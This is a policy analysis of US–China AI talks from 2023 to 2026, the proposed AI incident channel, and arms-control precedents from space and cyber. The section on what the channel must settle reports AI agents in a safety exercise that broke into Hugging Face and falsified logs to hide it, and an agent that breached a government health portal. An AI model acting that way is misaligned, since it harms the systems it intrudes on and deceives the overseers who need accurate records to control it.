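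## AI enters great-power talks, 2023–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Two months later the channel was still not working. The two governments did all this outside any nuclear negotiation, and by 2026 the most visible American negotiator was the Treasury secretary.

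### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American participants later said that they had raised runaway AI, meaning systems that escape human control, and that the Chinese delegation had turned the discussion to American export controls on advanced chips. China's government also complained about American restrictions in its public summary of the meeting. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

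Each side had raised the subject that worried it most. A lack of chips was the main constraint on Chinese AI companies, so Beijing had little reason to discuss safety with the United States unless it could also discuss US export controls on chips. Washington regarded the controls as a matter of national security and would not bargain over them.

On 16 November 2024, at a leaders' meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks four months earlier, so the statement did not come from a nuclear negotiation and has no verification procedure.

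### Three summits and two sets of readouts

Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments described the results on AI differently.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | A formal dialogue on AI governance, confirmed days later |
| Washington, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; next exchange "by" November; channel for SI incidents | "AI Dialogue"; next exchange "in" November; channel for AI incidents |
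| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | More communication on safety risks; AI always under human control |

The White House fact sheet on the Beijing summit is mostly about trade, such as 200 Boeing aircraft, beef plants and rare earths. It also includes an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", using the term in its broad sense. News of the AI talks came from Beijing instead, as the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported.

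US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Export controls had divided the delegations in Geneva. The presidents accepted the idea within a week.

Their governments then published nearly identical sentences about it. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same phrase, with "AI" in place of "SI", and lists the dialogue seventh of eight items. Neither text defines an incident, names the officials at either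 end of the channel or sets a date for opening it.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and an executive order in September 2026 officially replaced it with "super intelligence" in his administration. After the Washington summit, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence".

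Some of Washington's partners did much the same. In November, nine countries joined the United States in signing a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) mentions a footnote explaining that some signers call the technology artificial intelligence.

The disagreement could matter if anyone took the American term, "superintelligence", literally. Researchers usually reserve it for a system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, and an incident channel for such systems would cover very little today. But the White House uses the term for AI in general, and officials on both sides have discussed present-day dangers such as hacking. In the UN cyber talks, "cybersecurity" and "international information security" covered different subjects, whereas in the September texts the two governments seem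 to have agreed on the subject and left each side to name it.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the incident mechanism was still not operational, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

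Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, then had an unplanned lunch. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that day, he also said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails amount to warning each other of accidents, which requires no regulation of what companies build, but they are harder to reconcile if the guardrails include limits on the models themselves.

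Bessent reported the most specific result. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. The article reports that Xi called for better communication to guard against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

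Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima sentence, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it may require less human control. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Bessent also described the commitment in several ways, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. Outsiders cannot tell which he meant until the two governments publish an agreed text.

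The presidents discussed AI in November, which could count as the promised exchange, but they also had to cover Iran, soybeans and Taiwan at that meeting and seem unlikely to have compared methods of testing AI models. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the Dialogue, named delegations to it or declared the channel open by the beginning of December. Officials may have met quietly, but the trade talks suggest that the governments would have announced a meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the new Board of Trade held its first session by video on 13 November, and that the Chinese Commerce Ministry publicised both that session and plans for a working group on agriculture.

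### What the channel has to settle

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents, built on OpenAI's models, were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

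According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and the press coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had instead entered a Chinese company that stores hospital records, Chinese investigators would have spent at least four days looking at hundreds of coordinated intruders that had been launched by an American company and were covering their tracks. If the investigators had asked Washington, American officials could truthfully have answered that they knew nothing about it. A rule requiring each government to report the accidents it knows it has caused would have produced a message only after 20 July. The channel therefore has to carry questions from the victim as well as notices from the country where the agents came from.

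The two governments would have to decide which events call for a message. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face and Australian cases would meet Triolo's criterion but might not meet Chan's.

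A low threshold for reporting incidents would give the staff at each end regular practice and catch problems early, but it would also require Washington to keep telling Beijing about the failures of American companies. A high threshold would spare everyone that embarrassment, but officials would be using the channel for the first time in a serious crisis. A compromise might be to report small incidents in a periodic summary and serious ones immediately.

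Another Brookings scholar, Melanie Sisson, distinguished deliberate attacks that use AI from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. The channel would be more useful for accidents, because the victim of a deliberate attack would learn as little from a denial as Washington learned from Moscow's in 2016.

Domestic reporting is probably the hardest part to arrange quickly. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to tell their own governments about serious incidents. The July case, in which agents escaped from an exercise, suggests that such rules would have to cover testing as well as products on sale. They would also need short deadlines, because a company that finds its agents in someone else's network has to consider lawyers, customers and investors, and might prefer to finish its own investigation before telling anyone.

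Triolo expected each side to need dedicated technical staff to receive the message, who could work in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator. Senior officials can arrange a summit by phone, but a vice premier cannot judge whether an intruder is still active or which servers to disconnect. Sisson said that if an incident touched nuclear command systems, the message should reach both leaders quickly. The staff would therefore need authority to bypass several ministries, which a new office seldom has.

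The technical details needed to stop an intrusion may also be sensitive. The recipient would want the addresses of the machines involved, the times of access, the passwords the agents had stolen and the software flaw they had used. Logs containing this information might also show how capable the American model was and how its developer tested it. The flaw is even more sensitive because, if nobody has fixed it, telling Beijing would help the hospital company defend itself but would also give Chinese hackers a way into other networks. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. An initial message could leave out the logs and only identify the affected machines and confirm that the developer had shut down its agents.

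Even a full report might not prove that an intrusion was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Falsified logs make this harder, because the agents have tampered with the evidence that would clear the sender. A government could also launch an attack and blame a runaway agent. The best reassurance would probably be something the victim could observe, such as the intruders stopping soon after the victim asked for help.

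### A Treasury channel beside the nuclear talks

Bessent conducts the economic talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the two discussed the incident channel in September. Choosing a Treasury secretary made practical sense because the trade teams meet often, both presidents follow their work, and they had just produced results. A new group of AI specialists would have lacked these advantages. Using the economic track also kept AI separate from the suspended nuclear talks.

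But the two governments also have disputes on the economic track. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. Bessent's department helped draft the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump that week, so Beijing did not repeat its approach of 2024, at least in public. That restraint may be tested when the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. By 1 December the two governments were also arguing over an American warning to companies operating in China (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*).

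The arrangement also separates AI from the people who would have to handle the most dangerous incidents. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry listed separately from the AI channel. Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear weapons on the same day as their bilateral meeting. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that the three reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, and that Xi proposed another crisis communication mechanism. Kang's account of their statement mentions talks on nuclear proliferation and nuclear risks but not AI.

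If an AI agent accidentally entered a military warning network, the incident could therefore fall to any of three channels, none of which was clearly operating at the end of November. Russia takes part only in the one on nuclear weapons. Bessent's dialogue may well suit discussions of hospital records or the testing of commercial models. It is a poor place to ask how either country uses AI to detect missile launches, because the officers who know work elsewhere and would not want to tell a finance ministry.

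The phrase "strategic stability" does not bring the subjects together either. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Global Times that the Taiwan question bears directly on that stability. If the plan includes AI, Beijing could tie progress on AI to Taiwan, as it did with nuclear talks.

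### Nuclear command at the UN

Other governments have tried to discuss AI in nuclear command directly. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted by a large majority a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States and Russia voted against it.

Before the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States promised, with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The American vote therefore does not mean that Washington wants machines to launch missiles. The three countries seem more willing to make such promises themselves than to let a UN majority discuss how their command systems should work.

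The three-power promise of 2022 covers more than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima. Suppose an AI system sorts signals from warning satellites and reports to a president that missiles are on the way. The president alone decides whether to retaliate, which satisfies the Lima sentence. But the system has informed the decision, and the 2022 promise would also require a human to stay in control of that step. A false alarm at this stage is one of the likelier ways for AI to contribute to a nuclear war, because a leader with a few minutes to decide can do little to check the warning.

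China has accepted only the narrower wording. Russia has made no comparable public promise, and neither statement covers India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The NPT's 2026 review conference, scheduled for 27 April to 22 May in New York, overlapped with Trump's visit to Beijing. The overlap gave the United States and China an obvious occasion to repeat the Lima sentence, but the White House fact sheet on the visit mentions neither the conference nor human control of nuclear weapons.

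## What the precedents predict for AI, and how far the inference holds

The table lists the main attempts since the 1960s to deal with space or cyber operations in nuclear talks or alongside them. Governments linked the new subject to a nuclear agreement, made it a separate item in nuclear talks, or discussed it in a parallel channel or forum. The years run from the first formal proposal or talks to the first agreement or other result.

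| Subject | Venue | Form | Result | Years to result | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1966–67 | UN and US–Soviet talks | Parallel | Binding ban | Under 1 | Still in force |
| Satellites that verify treaties, 1969–72 | US–Soviet nuclear talks | Linked | Binding protection | 3 | Lapsed with the nuclear treaties, the last in 2026 |
| Antisatellite weapons, 1978–79 | US–Soviet talks | Parallel | None | – | Disputed terms, then Afghanistan |
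| Weapons in space, since 1981 | Conference on Disarmament | Parallel | None | – | Deadlocked |
| Missile defence and space, 1985–91 | Nuclear and Space Talks | Linked | None on space | – | Moscow dropped the link |
| Y2K false alarms, 1998–2000 | US–Russian centre | Parallel | Joint watch (CBM) | 1 | Closed on schedule |
| State use of ICTs, since 1998 | UN cyber groups | Parallel | Eleven voluntary norms | 17 | Continues |
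| Computer incidents, 2010–13 | US–Russian commission | Parallel | Three links (CBMs) | 3 | Crimea froze the working group; the nuclear centres' link survived |
| Openness about space activities, 2012–13 | UN space experts | Parallel | Voluntary CBMs | 1 | Finished with its report |
| Commercial cyber theft, 2013–15 | US–China talks | Parallel | Voluntary norm | 2 | Meetings lapsed after 2017 |
| Space and cyber operations, 2020–22 | US–Russian stability talks | Separate item | None | – | Invasion of Ukraine |
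| Destructive antisatellite tests, since 2020 | UN and national pledges | Parallel | Voluntary norm | 2 | Continues |
| Ransomware, 2021–22 | US–Russian security councils | Parallel | Arrests, no agreement | Under 1 | Invasion of Ukraine |
| Nuclear and space risks, 2023–24 | US–China arms control talks | Separate item | None | – | Arms sales to Taiwan |

### Eight agreements in fourteen attempts

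Eight of the fourteen attempts led to an agreement on the new subject: two binding rules, three voluntary norms and three sets of confidence-building measures. The ransomware channel led to arrests, and the other five attempts produced nothing on space or cyber operations. Both binding rules date from 1972 or earlier. Parallel channels did best, with seven agreements in ten attempts.

The 57 percent success rate across these fourteen attempts is not a reliable estimate for AI. Even if the attempts were independent trials, so small a sample would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent. They are not independent, because the same few governments took part in nearly all of them and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended two.

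The total also depends on how one divides the history into cases. The UN cyber talks count as one success here, but counting each expert group separately would add failures in 2005 and 2017. The Moscow centre for sharing missile-launch data could count as a success or a failure, because two presidents agreed to it in 2000 but it never opened. Governments also choose the form of talks to suit the problem, so parallel channels may have a better record partly because they dealt with easier subjects.

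Scholars who rely on nuclear history have the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and reports that some of them warn about reasoning from a single case with no counterfactual. A handful of cases can still help explain why attempts failed, and a theory that covers more than space and cyber helps with that explanation.

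### Telling weapons apart, and what inspectors would learn

The most relevant theory comes from *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. In arms control, each side needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but the inspections that provide it may also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Vaynman and Volpe argue that, other things being equal, two features of a technology determine how severe this dilemma is.

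They call the first feature distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the military version looks different, whether it is developed and deployed differently, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. A battleship is easy to distinguish because it has heavy guns and armour, and nobody can quickly convert a freighter into one. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer to tell them apart.

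The second feature, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. High integration makes inspection riskier. An inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones might learn how the country makes advanced power systems, whereas a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about the country's tanks.

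| | Easy to tell military use from civilian | Hard to tell military use from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, space before 1970 | Modest prospects: nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
| Many uses | Modest prospects: warships, combat aircraft | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, space after 1970, drones after 2006 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, from rifles to cyber weapons. They divided some into periods, which gave 29 episodes, and found four patterns. States limited long-range missiles and early space weapons without much trouble over civilian look-alikes. They accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants because inspectors would learn little about other forces. With warships and aircraft, they relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go. In the fourth group, which the two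 call the "dead zone", almost every attempt at arms control failed. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. This fit is suspiciously good, since they coded both the technologies and the outcomes, with only "high" or "low" on each scale, and a few borderline judgements could change the result. They count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary records no proposal to limit them. The dead zone also contains only five episodes, and two of those are space and cyber, so those two histories can't independently confirm what the theory implies for AI.

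Their coding puts space in a different category from around 1970. Early satellites did few jobs, and American officials believed they could detect nuclear weapons in orbit with their own intelligence, so the Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections. During the 1970s, new spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armies and companies came to depend on satellites for much more. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed to verify an antisatellite ban could "create an unacceptable risk". The risk of disclosure explains the 1979 dispute over the Space Shuttle well, but it explains less about the dispute over "hostile acts", which concerned when a state might break the rule.

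Cyber weapons were hard to distinguish and widely used throughout the study period (1969 to 2020). In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe mention the US–China pledge of 2015 and the UN consensus of 2021 but argue that such commitments fall short of arms control. They therefore count cyber as a failure, while the table of fourteen attempts lists voluntary norms as the outcome.

### Where AI falls on the two scales

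Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They did not test this prediction, because their dataset excludes technologies that only enable or improve weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, belong in the dead zone. A model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army's hackers, and switching it between these jobs may take only new instructions. To determine its purpose, an inspector would have to examine how the model works and what people do with it, which would reveal commercial and military secrets. A specialised military model might be easier to recognise, but only for someone who already had access to it.

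The case of AI chips is less clear. Vaynman and Volpe code semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used and hard to sort into military and civilian. That coding is right for a rule about what chips are used for, but a rule about the amount of computing does not require anyone to know its purpose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a set amount of computing, whoever ran it. Because large clusters of chips need power, cooling and buildings, Daley places them between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to monitor.

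Suppose such an agreement covered any training run that used more than 100,000 chips, and inspectors found two sites with 60,000 each. They could count the chips without learning what the model was for. To tell whether both sites were training the same model, they would need records of network traffic and workloads, which could also reveal how the developer works and how quickly the country could put its computers to military use. Under a rule about quantity, then, chips are like warships in that detection is manageable and the main problem is how much inspection would disclose.

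AI in nuclear command does not fit the theory's scales well. Its use is narrow, and a launch centre is easy to tell apart from a civilian site. But a treaty would have to verify whether a human or a program makes a decision, which outsiders cannot see. The nearest category is therefore nuclear technology, for which the theory expects inspections. No nuclear power is likely to allow them here, because the command system is among a state's most sensitive secrets. The integration scale does not capture this secrecy, since it measures only how widely a technology is used. Promises without verification, such as the sentence Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima in 2024, are probably the most that governments will accept for now.

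### Contact channels come before limits

The US–Russia cyber links of 2013 are the best evidence for this prediction. The two governments agreed on them without restricting any tools, and thirteen years later they still have not agreed on any cyber limit. A channel may therefore never lead to a limit.

Space is the main exception. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, four years before they promised to tell each other about interference with their missile warning systems. They could agree to the ban because neither had much use for nuclear weapons in orbit, whereas Washington and Beijing both see advanced AI as very useful.

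The AI talks fit the prediction if "limits" means limits on capability. The presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, and no restriction on models or chips was under negotiation. But the Lima sentence, a behaviour norm, came almost two years earlier, so states can agree on conduct before they agree on a channel.

### Limits fail where nobody can define the object

Cyber weapons are the clearest example. Russia raised the idea of banning them in 1998, but no definition emerged that covered attackers' code without also covering the tools of spies or security companies.

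States can still agree to a vague ban if they do not much want the weapon, as they did with the Outer Space Treaty. They also agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons whose technology is very hard to separate from medicine, though Moscow violated it. Poor definitions therefore seem to matter most when one side wants to keep a weapon that the other wants to ban, as with interceptors in space.

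Trump and Xi left their AI guardrails undefined in Shenzhen, but they were not drafting a limit, so this does not yet test the prediction. A limit based on computing power would avoid the need to define dangerous AI, but only for a while. Daley notes that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and that some models improve by using more computing power after training. A threshold that marked the frontier when governments signed could therefore mean little a few years later.

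### Bilateral channels end with political crises, and UN forums survive

In 2022 the invasion of Ukraine ended both the US–Russian stability talks and the ransomware channel. But the UN working group on cyber security, which included both governments, kept meeting and adopted its final report in 2025. A government that left a UN forum would let a rival shape the text without it, whereas suspending a bilateral channel is an easy way to show anger.

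The link between the US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres is the best counterexample, because it also carried nuclear messages and survived Russia's annexation of Crimea, its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and its suspension of New START. Survival is also a low standard for a UN body, since the Conference on Disarmament has lasted for decades without negotiating anything.

So far the US–China AI talks have not followed the pattern. The 2024 round was not repeated under Biden, but no single crisis ended the talks. New American chip curbs just before the Shenzhen summit did not stop the leaders from discussing AI. A dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test. An AI channel would be more likely to last if officials also used it for routine business, which they do not yet do.

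### Linkage delays nuclear deals

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports this prediction, since it could not go ahead until Mikhail Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on American missile defence in return. In 1972, by contrast, Moscow and Washington limited offensive missiles and missile defences together and protected verification satellites in the same bargain. This linkage worked because both governments wanted each part.

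There has been no nuclear deal for AI to delay, but the AI talks offer some evidence about linkage in general. The 2024 meeting, at which China raised export controls on chips, produced no results, while the talks of September 2026 left the controls out and produced the agreement on an incident channel. The change of presidents could also explain the difference. Because the channel is now part of the economic talks, a trade dispute is more likely to delay it than a dispute over warheads.

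### Norms on visible acts win majorities before they win rivals

Most governments voted at the UN in 2022 for a ban on destructive antisatellite tests, but Russia, China and India did not.

Rival powers can also reach an agreement before other countries do. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the 1963 test ban, and other countries joined later. China's 2015 pledge on commercial hacking covered activity that is hard to detect, and China made it directly to the United States, under threat of sanctions.

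On AI, Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear decisions without waiting for a General Assembly majority. A year later, the Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command by a large majority, with the United States and Russia opposed. Both concerned conduct that outsiders cannot observe. Whether conduct is visible may therefore matter less for winning votes than whether most voting states have anything to give up. Visibility matters more afterwards, when someone has to show that a state broke the rule.

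### What is different about AI

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems. Governments rely on them to report accidents, and would have to impose any limit by law on firms with the money and lawyers to resist it. This weakens the comparison with the first decades of space, when governments ran nearly everything, more than the comparison with cyber security, where companies already own many of the networks. Agreement is still possible when private companies are involved. Vaynman and Volpe note that the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets, yet the treaty has an intrusive verification system.

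An AI accident may harm the developer's own country first. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, is based in New York. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to prevent such accidents, as they had with Y2K. This may be the best reason to expect more from AI talks than from talks on cyber attacks. But unlike the Y2K fault, an AI accident has a culprit, and companies may decide that a lead is worth the risk.

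Large computing sites are easier to watch than malware, but Daley warns that better analysis can partly erode this advantage. It lets a monitor detect more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same records, so the monitored state releases less. Its rival is then less certain and more inclined to demand access. In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. Science alone could not settle how many inspections to require, and it would not settle how many undeclared training runs a government should be willing to risk missing.

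AI also changes much faster than diplomats usually work. The UN cyber talks took 17 years to produce their norms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier data centre that was built in about four months, and recommends that any state leaving an agreement on training give four months' notice so the others can respond. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the ABM Treaty and START, states what conditions would fulfil its purpose and allow its limits to end. That omission would matter more for AI, because companies and governments would give up large benefits while the limits lasted.

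Fast technical change can also make arms limits easier to verify. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked different from space rockets, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. If armed forces adopt specialised AI that differs clearly from commercial products, limits might become easier to check. At present, though, general-purpose models seem to be making military and commercial AI harder to tell apart.

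### What scholars expect

Supporters of CBMs for AI generally make modest claims. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) treats the September agreement as a set of CBMs and sees reason for "some optimism" because the United States and the Soviet Union managed such measures during the Cold War. It also warns that negotiating them can become an end in itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls them "not a panacea" but sees a shared interest in avoiding accidental war. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on innovation. It adds that the Lima sentence took a year of difficult diplomacy.

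Chinese scholars have voiced similar hopes. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in expert discussions reports that many specialists on both sides share concerns about where AI is heading. Xiao is more cautious, arguing in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that confidence-building measures on AI would require the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma, in which each state's defensive steps look threatening to the other. The record suggests that this is not necessary, since Washington and Moscow agreed on notifications in 1971 and risk reduction centres in 1987 while each still had thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

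Sceptics think the obstacle is political. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that technology races are about politics and that American and Chinese aims for the world order are "fundamentally at odds". The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls an effective agreement on AI safety "unattainable" as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisals for breaking its word. It describes nuclear weapons as probably "a class of one", the only military field where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

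This argument is persuasive for limits on capability, which China would see as a way to keep it behind. It is much less persuasive for an incident channel, which would not set either side back in the race. The claim about nuclear weapons will be tested if the two governments publish the wider promise on military decisions that Scott Bessent described in November. The class would then nominally have at least two members, though the governments would give up very little if the promise were loose enough.

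According to Hatz, some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and nothing like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, because it can show which policies will not transfer. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, seems to offer a warning that does transfer. Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and Beijing could say the same of any AI agreement that froze the current distribution of chips.

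Daley calls the analogy between nuclear arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic", which seems about right. The nuclear record helps explain how inspections work and what information they give away. Cyber is a better guide to attribution, definitions and private networks. Space is a better guide to rules whose violation others can see. But some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have no such reason for restraint, and might not even want to warn its rival. The closest precedent is probably the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan refused to restrict even in return for deep Soviet nuclear cuts.
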